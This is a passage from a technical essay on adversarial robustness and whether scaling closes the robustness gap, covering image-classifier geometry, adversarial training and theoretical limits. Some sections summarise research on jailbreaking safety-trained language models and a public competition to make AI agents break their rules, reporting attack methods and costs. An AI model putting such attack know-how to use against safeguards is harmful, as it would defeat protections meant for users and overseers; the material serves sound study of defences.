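Replaying the starting positions that had caused falls in training was much less effective, taking a median of about 10,000 trials to find a failure. The predictor had evidently learned something general about what makes a position dangerous.

The result supports premise 3. The rarity of the final robot's falls did not determine how much effort it took to find one, because the search used information from weaker versions that failed in similar ways. This advantage disappears if a stronger system fails in entirely new ways.

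### The distance to the nearest error

For image classifiers, simple geometry shows that guided search can depend only weakly on the failure rate. A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. In this example, the model labels the picture correctly, and a flat plane at distance d from the picture separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s is then added to every pixel value.

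A noisy copy is an error only if the noise carries it across the plane. Movement parallel to the plane makes no difference, and in the one direction that matters, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation s, however many dimensions the picture has. The error rate is therefore the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than d/s standard deviations. Turning this round gives

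d = s × Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)

where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile, the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. It is 2.33s at an error rate of 1% and 4.75s at one in a million, so a 10,000-fold improvement only doubles the distance. Doubling it again would require an error rate of about 1 in 10^21.

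Random noise, on the other hand, covers a very long distance in a space with many dimensions because each dimension adds a little. In n dimensions, its length is about s√n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so typical noise has a length of about 388s. The table compares this with the distance to the nearest error.

| Error rate in noise | Random noisy copies needed for even odds of an error | Distance to the nearest error | How many times closer than typical noise |
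|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 2.33s | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | 3.72s | 104 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 690,000 | 4.75s | 82 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 690 million | 6.00s | 65 |

So even when random noise causes an error only one time in a million, an attacker can cause one with a change about 80 times smaller than the noise. A person may not notice the change. The noise rarely causes an error because nearly all of its length is in directions that don't bring the input closer to one.

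The attacker can use the model's gradient to find the right direction. In the idealised case of a perfectly flat boundary, one gradient calculation gives the direction of the nearest error, and it takes the same amount of computation whether the error rate is 1% or one in a billion. A lower error rate still helps the defender, because the attacker has to make a larger change to reach an error. A threat model that limits changes to 4s would exclude every error for the model with an error rate of one in a million, but not for the model with a rate of 1%.

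The result depends on the number of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which noise with standard deviation s = 0.1 produces a 1% error rate, and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. In three dimensions, typical noise has a length of about 0.17, so the attacker gains nothing over chance. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph, typical noise has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

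### Why a plane is the best case

Real boundaries between classes are not flat, but at a given error rate, no other shape keeps errors further from the median noisy copy of a picture than a flat boundary does. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all noisy copies are within s × Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary puts the median copy at exactly that distance.

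The reason is similar to why a soap bubble is round, which is that a sphere has the least surface for its volume. Expanding the error region by a small margin in every direction makes it cover more noisy copies. The increase is smallest when the region has the least boundary, and for this kind of noise, a flat cut has the least boundary for a given error rate. Scattered patches with the same error rate have more boundary, so the same margin covers more additional copies.

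This guarantee applies to the noisy copies, not to the original picture. Suppose a peculiar classifier made mistakes only when the noise was longer than 389.6s, which happens in about 1% of noisy copies. The original picture would then be 389.6s from the nearest error, while a typical noisy copy would be less than 2s away. Whether original pictures are also close to errors is therefore an empirical question about trained networks.

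### Spheres and photographs

The first careful test used an artificial problem for which the researchers knew every right answer. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions was on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A gradient search that could move only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the smaller sphere were 1.25 apart.

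Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for the spheres like the one for noise. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, and it is largest when the error region is a cap cut off by a plane. With a 1% error rate and 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Three very different networks, the largest with 29 million parameters, came close to the limit for their error rates, so on this problem the average distance could increase much further only if the error rate fell substantially.

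In another of their experiments, average-case performance improved while worst-case performance got worse. They set a simple network's parameters to values that produced no mistakes, then continued ordinary training from there. The average loss kept falling as the network became slightly more confident on typical points, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

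But scale did eliminate every error in one case, when the same simple network trained on an unlimited supply of new points. When it trained on only a million points, adversarial examples remained even though its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. So premise 2, that scaling leaves some errors, can be false when the problem is simple, the network suits it and data are unlimited.

Ford and colleagues then tested photographs. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. Most pictures came close to this ratio, for both small photographs and ImageNet. The pattern held for networks trained in the ordinary way, on noisy pictures and on adversarial examples, though adversarial training pushed errors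 somewhat further away than they would be with a flat boundary.

An ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda picture "miniature poodle". The noise had a length of about 31. If the decision boundary were flat, that error rate would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture. An adversarial attack found one at 0.189, and it found another error at 0.024 when any wrong answer counted.

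Ford and colleagues found that errors in the networks of 2018 and 2019 were about as close to ordinary inputs as one would expect from how often the networks failed in noise. This explained much about adversarial examples, which many researchers had attributed to some strange defect in the boundary between classes.

### Whether real pictures behave like noise

The sphere result depends on a property called concentration of measure. Most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to any given equator, so most points are near even a small cap. Gilmer and colleagues themselves questioned whether photographs have this property. On handwritten digits, they constructed an error region that covered 1% of the data but was an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the data allows errors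 to be much farther away than the network's were.

Later measurements strengthened this objection. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from real datasets and found that it could not be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined the estimate for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that RobustBench uses. For pixel changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, it found that concentration alone would allow an adversarial risk as low as 6.3%, down from 18.1% under the earlier method. The most robust classifier on RobustBench has a risk of about 26%. Concentration doesn't rule out a classifier that reaches 6.3%, though such a classifier might be impossible to learn. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that any realistic limit must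 account for the photographs' labels, which concentration ignores.

The objection hardly affects the noise result. The researchers added the noise themselves, so they knew it was normally distributed, and the inequality applies to any classifier. The objection does weaken any claim that a small error rate on ordinary photographs is enough to guarantee that most of them have errors nearby.

A different objection is that adversarial examples may not belong to the data. Almost any random setting of 150,000 pixel values looks like static, and real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, called the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still wrong just beside it. The fewer dimensions the manifold has compared with the space around it, the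 more directions lead off it, and ordinary training gives the model no examples off the manifold.

Testing this requires knowing exactly where the manifold is, and nobody knows that for photographs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, therefore generated pictures of curves and trained a network to decide whether each curve crossed itself. They could calculate the right answer for any curve and restrict an attack to changes that produced another genuine curve. After training on 66 million pictures, the network was 98.75% accurate.

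An attack that changed the pixels too slightly to see easily cut accuracy to 12.86%. When Kindermans and Staats restricted the attack to genuine curves, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The remaining errors were mostly on hard cases, such as curves that only just crossed themselves, which a person might well get wrong too. The pixel attack caused errors on both easy and hard curves.

They also added noise to the training pictures, so the network had to learn the right answers around the manifold as well as on it. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%.

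Ford and colleagues had found that the same noise training worked much less well on photographs. Photographs are a harder problem because their labels are ambiguous and ImageNet has far fewer pictures than the curve experiment used. The defence also weakened slightly at higher resolution. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their pictures and kept the attack equally strong per pixel, accuracy fell to 88.52%. They did not expect noise training to keep working indefinitely, because the space around a manifold grows very quickly with dimension.

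If adversarial examples are mostly off the data manifold, the failure rate p from the start of this section is the wrong quantity to watch, because a model's error rate on ordinary inputs could fall to zero while errors remained on inputs near them. More ordinary data would then do little to protect the model from attack, as the five-step argument predicts, but mainly because the training data lacks off-manifold examples rather than because failures are rare.

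### One problem or two

Ford and colleagues concluded that researchers studying random corruption and those studying adversarial attack are working on "essentially the same problem in two different ways". As evidence, they showed that training on noise somewhat improves resistance to attack, and that adversarial training improves accuracy in noise. They also tested several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none had improved accuracy in noise. They argued that anyone proposing a new defence should first check whether it improves accuracy in noise, because that is much easier to measure than resistance to attack.

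If average-case and worst-case performance differ only in degree, a model that makes fewer errors under random noise also becomes harder to attack, but much more slowly. Suppose error under noise falls as C^−0.2, where C is training compute, as average error did in the earlier example. Reducing it 10,000-fold would take 10^20 times as much compute and would only double the distance to the nearest error. Scaling could in principle close the robustness gap, but it would take more compute than anyone could afford.

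A faster way to move errors further away is to make the model withstand more noise. The distance is also proportional to s, so a model that withstands twice as much noise at the same error rate has errors twice as far away. Noise training and adversarial training both work largely in this way, and scaling laws for adversarial training measure how much compute it takes. But learning to withstand noise is hard. One network trained on noisy photographs was 99.9% accurate on its training pictures but only 77.5% on new pictures with the same noise, while an ordinary network gets about 95% on clean ones.

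The evidence for a single problem is strong for errors in noise but much weaker for errors on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training usually improves robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy, which would be strange if the two were the same thing. It also doesn't help with every corruption. On photographs with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Even for noise there is an exception. Adversarial training made a classifier of handwritten digits more resistant to small adversarial changes but no better in noise, because its decision boundary was not close to flat.

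The geometry also doesn't carry over directly to language models. Words can't change by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, so there is no obvious equivalent of s. The retry formula still applies. Guided search is also possible, though not necessarily more efficient, as the gradient attack on Tulu 3 showed.

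## Larger models that were not trained against attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the first large public test of whether larger language models are harder to attack, starting with models not trained to resist attack.

The experiments mainly used Pythia, an open family of ten language models that share one design and one set of training text and range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also included Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning gave each model a short extra round of training on 20,000 examples of a single classification task. The six tasks were spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding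 which of two words is longer.

Classification tasks make the comparison cleaner, because the right answer is clear and small models do most of them nearly as well as large ones. The smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate at detecting spam and the largest 99%. A large difference under attack would therefore not simply mean that the smaller model couldn't do the task.

All three attacks added a short string of text to the input. One drew the string at random, up to 1,280 times. Another built the string piece by piece over 25 rounds without using gradients. The strongest used the model's gradient to improve the string, for ten rounds on three tasks and two rounds on the other three. Howe and colleagues chose these limits so that the attacks would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

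They measured the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turned into mistakes. This is a budgeted risk that excludes the model's ordinary mistakes. Larger models usually make fewer ordinary mistakes, so including them would have made larger models look more robust for that reason alone.

### Size on its own

The gradient attack succeeded on almost 100% of film reviews against the smallest Pythia model, but on less than 20% against the largest. Increasing size from 124 million parameters to 6.7 billion made the attack more successful on spam, and size made no visible difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness. The other two attacks gave similarly mixed results.

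Larger models were often, but not reliably, harder to attack. Task difficulty doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, ordinary accuracy rose by about nine percentage points on film reviews and about eight on word length, yet robustness improved only on film reviews.

In a seventh test, larger models were more robust at every step. Howe and colleagues asked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 for harmful information and counted how often the gradient attack turned a refusal into an answer. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already received safety training. Howe and colleagues think this is why size helped, since they found elsewhere that larger models learn more from each example of an attack. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly on the chat models.

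### The price of each attempt

An attacker who can spend more compute does better against models of every size. If p is the success rate and κ the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow

log(p / (1 − p)) = a log κ + b

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. When p is small, this is close to a power law in which p grows as κ^a. A small value of a helps the defender, because success then rises slowly with compute. Larger models often had smaller values, but on password matching and word length, size hardly affected a for the gradient attack.

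A larger model takes more compute to run, so each attempt at an attack uses more compute even if the model is just as easy to fool. Howe and colleagues removed this effect by dividing the attacker's compute by the compute used to pre-train the model. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so one round of attack is the same fraction of pre-training compute at every size, and the ratio depends only on the number of rounds. Larger Pythia models consistently needed more rounds to reach a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number.

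Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured the effect of model size, using chat versions of Qwen2.5 with the same kind of safety training. They made 200 harmful requests and gave each attack up to ten steps. The compute figures below are averages per request, in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Compute to break half the requests: 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Rise from 0.5B to 7B | Requests broken within ten steps: 0.5B | 7B |
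|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the model's gradients | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% | 94% |

Much of the 20-fold rise may come from the compute needed to run a larger model rather than from greater robustness. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest and takes about 15 times as much compute to run. If the compute per attack step grew in the same proportion, the number of steps rose by a factor of only 20/15, or about 1.3.

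The real factor is somewhat higher, because each step also includes a call to a separate model that judges whether the answer is harmful, and this call takes the same compute whatever the target. The judge can't have used more than about 8 trillion operations per step, since the template attack needed only 8.2 trillion in total against the smallest model. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula, the rest of a gradient step takes roughly 13 trillion operations against the smallest model and 200 trillion against the largest. With 8 trillion added to both, a step against the largest model takes about ten times as many operations, which leaves a factor of two for the extra steps. The additional compute per step therefore accounts for a factor of 10 to 15 in the 20-fold increase, and greater resistance for a factor of 1.3 to 2.

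The same reasoning limits how much model size can have helped against the template attack. A step never takes less compute in a larger model, so the number of steps rose at most 2.8-fold.

A higher attack cost raises the work factor whatever its source, but a larger model also costs the developer and every ordinary user more to run. The template attack was the cheapest at all three sizes, so it determines the work factor, which rose only 2.8-fold for a 15-fold increase in size. If that trend continued, a model a thousand times larger would cost only about 14 times as much to break. Three sizes are too few to trust such a forecast, but the measured rise is far below the thousandfold rise per generation that would refute premise 3.

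The attacks also take little computing time in absolute terms. The gradient attack took at most about ten hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, or three minutes per request. The other two attacks each took at most an hour, or 18 seconds per request.

An attacker can save some compute by searching on a small model and sending the result to a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the gradient attack on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried its output on Qwen3, a newer 8-billion-parameter model. The attack succeeded on 15% of the requests, and further searching on the small model added little.

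Safety training changed the compute needed for the template attack more than model size did. The attack took about 9 trillion operations against the base version of Tulu 3 and 52.4 trillion after the model had learned from example answers. Two further stages of training reduced that to 25.7 trillion. The model's size was the same throughout.

A second, partly overlapping set of harmful requests gave almost the same results for model size, with rises of 19.8-fold for the gradient attack and 2.7-fold for templates. None of the attackers adapted to a particular model's defences, so the true work factors may be lower.

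### Results that favour larger models

Other researchers have found that robustness does improve steadily with size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They altered pictures by shifting the colours, laying geometric patterns over them, adding objects, or adding blur and noise, and they also used artistic renderings. They then counted how often a model that had labelled the original correctly got the altered version wrong. The average over all these changes was close to

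success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

This gives 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. The trend is clear within the tested range, but the line can't stay straight, because it would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters.

Training data seemed to matter less than model size. Ten times as many training pictures were associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, but larger models also tend to train on more pictures. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points while that of size stayed at 12.5. This counts against the assumption in the forum exchange about KataGo that data and parameters would have similar effects. The quality of the data may matter more than the amount. The most robust model, which failed on 10.3% of the altered pictures, had trained on 142 million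 carefully selected pictures, and models trained on about 155 times as much data were slightly less robust.

Zimmerli and colleagues call these changes black-box attacks, but they did hardly any searching. They fixed the changes in advance or drew them at random, without using a model's answers to find the most damaging one. The result is therefore one attacker's average success rate per attempt, which behaves like average-case performance on unusual pictures.

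This result is consistent with the others once the measure is clear. The 36 models included many versions of CLIP, and models trained with CLIP's method failed on about 28% of the altered pictures on average. CLIP scored 0.0% when an attacker searched for small pixel changes. A model's average failure rate can improve with size while its score under attack stays the same. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient attacks to future work.

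A theoretical argument for larger models is harder to set aside, because it does concern a worst case. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They let an adversary move the whole distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ and derived a limit on the damage:

worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + Aρ√(d/m) + ρ²/(2√N) + a small term

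Here m is the width of an attention head, a part of the network that relates pieces of the prompt to one another. N is the number of examples, d is how many numbers it takes to describe a task, and A depends on the model. Making the heads four times as wide halves the second term, so the adversary can move twice as far before that term returns to its old value. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safe distance grows at least as fast as √m.

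The conclusion has limits even within the theory. The third term doesn't contain m, so once ρ is large enough for that term to dominate, only more examples help, not wider heads. The factor √(d/m) also depends on the assumption that wider heads make the model's predictions less sensitive to changes in the task. The theorem covers a simplified one-layer network that solves linear equations, not a full language model.

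Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on prompts in which some examples had the wrong label. They recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which each model stayed above 70% accuracy. On a task about safe and unsafe text, with eight examples per prompt, that share was 44% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 51% for 1.5 billion, 59% for 3 billion and 47% for 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop from 3 billion to 7 billion to the larger model having fewer layers.

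The paper describes this as a qualitative stress test, which seems right. The flipped labels were not chosen to do the most harm, so the test measures average-case performance on damaged prompts, not the worst case in the theorem. Across the 21 models, tolerance of wrong labels correlated closely with ordinary accuracy (0.90), partly because a model that scores below 70% before any labels are flipped has no tolerance by definition.

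### Capable agents in a public competition

These experiments used fairly small models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 22 of the leading models of the time, acting as agents that can take actions. In a public competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded.

When the researchers tested the agents on a subset of the competition's attacks, the success rate per target came close to 100% within ten queries for most models. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed only about 30% of the time. The rate was higher because the competitors had already searched for attacks that worked, so it no longer reflected their failed attempts. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

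If nearly every model fails on nearly every target within ten queries, the more capable models can't be much safer against an attacker with that budget. Each attempt may still have been less likely to succeed against them, which would matter if an attacker had only one try. The competition is also weaker evidence about size than the controlled experiments, because its models came from different developers and differed in safety training as well as scale.

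### What changes with adversarial training

Size helps more when models are trained against attack. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers adversarially in repeated rounds. In each round they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training lowers it in image classifiers.

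Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but needed more compute to get there, because each round used more. Those that began with an advantage over smaller models kept it but did not increase it.

Larger models generalised better to a new threat model. Howe and colleagues trained models against attacks that put the attacker's string at the end of the input, then tested them with the string 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected.

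Search engines show the same change from irregular to regular. In dense retrieval, a model turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and matches those that are close together. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained such models with 0.5 million to 87 million parameters. They attacked the models by replacing important words in documents with synonyms to push the documents up the rankings, and measured the models' loss on the altered documents. This loss is again a budgeted risk, though for only one kind of attack.

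Robustness tended to improve with scale in models with ordinary training, but so unevenly that Liu and colleagues could not fit a scaling law. They could fit one for adversarially trained models, and it explained 91% of the variation with model size and 99.5% of the variation with the amount of data.

Their results allow the comparison FAR.AI had proposed, between how fast average-case and worst-case performance improve. Each scaling law gives the loss as (constant/scale)^exponent plus a floor that scaling can't remove. For model size, the exponent was 1.14 under attack and 0.87 on ordinary searches, so the removable part of the loss fell faster under attack. For data, it was 0.80 under attack and 0.87 on ordinary searches, so the removable part fell slightly more slowly under attack. Neither result fits the idea that robustness always improves much more slowly than average-case performance,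 but both come from small models trained against the same kind of attack.

The attacker can scale up too. For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training, using logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles their compute, the attacker must double theirs to maintain that success rate. The slope was below 1 at every size they studied.

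If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the compute an attacker needs by only about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their compute would have more than they needed, and the success rate would rise above 2%. If both sides increased their compute a hundredfold, the attacker would have ten times as much as they needed.

A slope below 1 means that the defender gets less and less for each doubling of compute, not that the attack takes less compute than the defence in total. The slope also describes a defender who keeps training the same model. For a given amount of adversarial training compute, larger models tended to take more compute to attack, so a developer who increases size and adversarial training together does better than the slope suggests. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage this way if the trend continues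 in models larger than those they tested.

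## What it takes to train an image classifier against attack

Adversarial training made the effect of scale more regular in language models and search engines, but those experiments are recent and used small models. Adversarial training has been studied for much longer in image classifiers. Their task is easy, since a young child can tell a cat from a truck, and the threat model is precisely defined. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that RobustBench uses, the attacker sees the whole model and may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. If adversarial training and scale can close the robustness gap anywhere, they should be able to close it on this task.

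### Minimising a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

min over θ of E[max over allowed changes d of loss(f(x + d), y)]

θ stands for the parameters of the model f, and the expression after "min over θ of" is the adversarial risk. An attack solves the inner maximization for one picture at a time. Training solves the outer minimization by looking for parameters that keep the average of those maxima low. If the risk were zero, no attack within the threat model could succeed, even one nobody has invented yet. In practice, training uses only the changes that its own attack finds.

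Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version of the method. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and the attack starts by shifting each one at random by up to 8 steps. It then uses the gradient to move every value 2 steps in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any value that is now more than 8 steps from the original. After ten rounds of this, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture. It then repeats the attack on the next batch of pictures, using the updated model.

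Training this way takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training. An ordinary step takes as much compute as running the model three times. A step with the attack takes about 27 runs: about 20 for the ten rounds of attack, one for the model's answer on the unaltered picture, and six for the final update, which uses both versions of the picture.

The final update can change which alteration is worst, so fixing one weakness might open a bigger one. But by Danskin's theorem, if the functions are smooth, a small parameter change that reduces the loss at the worst alteration also reduces the maximum loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

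Running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures produced similar final losses, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it can't rule out a rare alteration that raises the loss much more.

The smallest networks could learn to read handwritten digits with ordinary training, but when trained against a strong attack they learned nothing and gave the same answer for every picture. Larger networks had lower loss under attack. The best network for digits was 98.8% accurate on unaltered pictures and 89.3% under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

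### Progress since 2017

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists the best results since then, measured with a standard set of four attacks. In May 2026 its newest entries still dated from 2024. The table's last column gives the best accuracy of any ordinary model, as collected by Bunzel.

| Pictures | Limit per pixel value | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
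|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 steps | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 steps | 59.68% | 78.62% | 91.00% |

The best result on CIFAR-10 was 59.53% among entries from 2019, 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, said that the trend up to 2020 had pointed to about 90% by the time he spoke, but that progress had plateaued despite some 9,000 papers on the subject. The best result rose by about eight points between 2020 and 2024, so "plateaued" is a little strong, but progress was much slower than the earlier trend had suggested.

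Carlini also considers this the easiest robustness problem to evaluate, because the gradient lets anyone search for failures automatically. Even so, researchers often get the evaluation wrong. One defence from a leading security conference seemed to become more accurate under attack, but its accuracy fell to 5% after he changed one character in the code.

### The cost in data

Theorists have proposed several reasons why robust training might be so hard. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attack on almost all of its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones. The network was large enough to be robust on its training pictures, so perhaps it needed more of them.

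They then used an artificial problem to prove that robust learning can need more data. Each example has d coordinates and belongs to one of two classes, centred at θ and −θ (θ now stands for a point, not for parameters). The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size and are hidden by normal noise with standard deviation σ, on the order of d^(1/4). The class is almost impossible to tell from one coordinate but nearly certain from all of them together. A single labelled example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of a new point by the matching coordinate of the example, adds up the products and checks the sign.

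An attacker who may shift every coordinate by a small amount ε can defeat this classifier. The reason is easiest to see with rough magnitudes:

1. The true signal contributes about d to the sum, or 1 per coordinate.
2. The classifier's weights come from one noisy example, so they are about σ in size. The attacker can therefore change the sum by about dεσ, which is enough to flip the answer if εσ is more than 1.
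3. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights to σ/√n, so the classifier is safe once εσ/√n is below 1.
4. This means that n must be at least about ε²σ², which is on the order of ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any classifier is wrong about half the time under attack, no better than guessing. For a fixed ε, the extra data needed grows as √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture of the usual size. These figures leave out constants and assume the data form two clouds of normally distributed points, so they don't estimate how much extra data real photographs would need.

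The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every pixel is black or white. Linear classifiers again need far more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white needs only one example. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robust training worked on them so early.

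This result gives mixed support to the claim that scale will fix robustness. A larger model would not help in the first problem, because the limit applies to every model. More data would help, and the increase needed, a factor of √d, is large but not impossible.

### The cost in parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a minimum model size. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the constant is small, a small alteration can't move the output far. For a model with p parameters that closely fits n examples of dimension d, they proved that

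Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

where "roughly" leaves out logarithms and a factor for how closely the model fits. Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters, but with so few the constant is at least about √d. Bringing it down to around 1 takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The proof works by counting. In a space with many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match a set of random labels. For one function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions that differ enough to matter. For at least one of them to match, p must be at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

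The law assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the model fits part of it. It also assumes isoperimetry, a form of the concentration property that photographs may lack. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that for data in general, about n parameters may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) extends the law to common classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to models with several outputs and to examples that depend on one another.

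Bubeck and Sellke also made an estimate for real pictures, which they called highly speculative. They guessed that ImageNet pictures effectively have a few thousand dimensions, rather than the roughly 200,000 their size suggests. With 14 million pictures, a robust model would then need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the networks people had trained to be robust had 100 million to 1 billion. For handwritten digits, the same reasoning gives 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments by Mądry's group, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million, so the estimate was somewhat high but far closer than an estimate of one parameter per example would have been.

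This is the best theoretical support for the hope, raised in the exchange about KataGo, that past defences failed because the networks were too small. But the law gives only a necessary size. About nd parameters are enough to describe a smooth function through all the training points, but even if training found that function, it might still misclassify new pictures.

### The cost in computation

Even with enough data and parameters, finding a robust classifier might take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists this as one of four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. The others are that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too much data, and that nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

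They thought it unlikely that no robust classifier exists, because people seem to be fairly robust classifiers. Against the explanation that training one takes too many examples, they proved that if one of M candidate classifiers is robust, a number of examples proportional to log M is enough to identify a robust one. The artificial problem that Schmidt's group used has about 2^d candidate classifiers, so it never takes more than about d examples. But identifying the right candidate may mean checking all 2^d of them.

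Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task to show that computation can be the obstacle. A simple linear classifier learns the task quickly. A robust classifier also exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find one. But any algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as gradient-based training does, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension to find one. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

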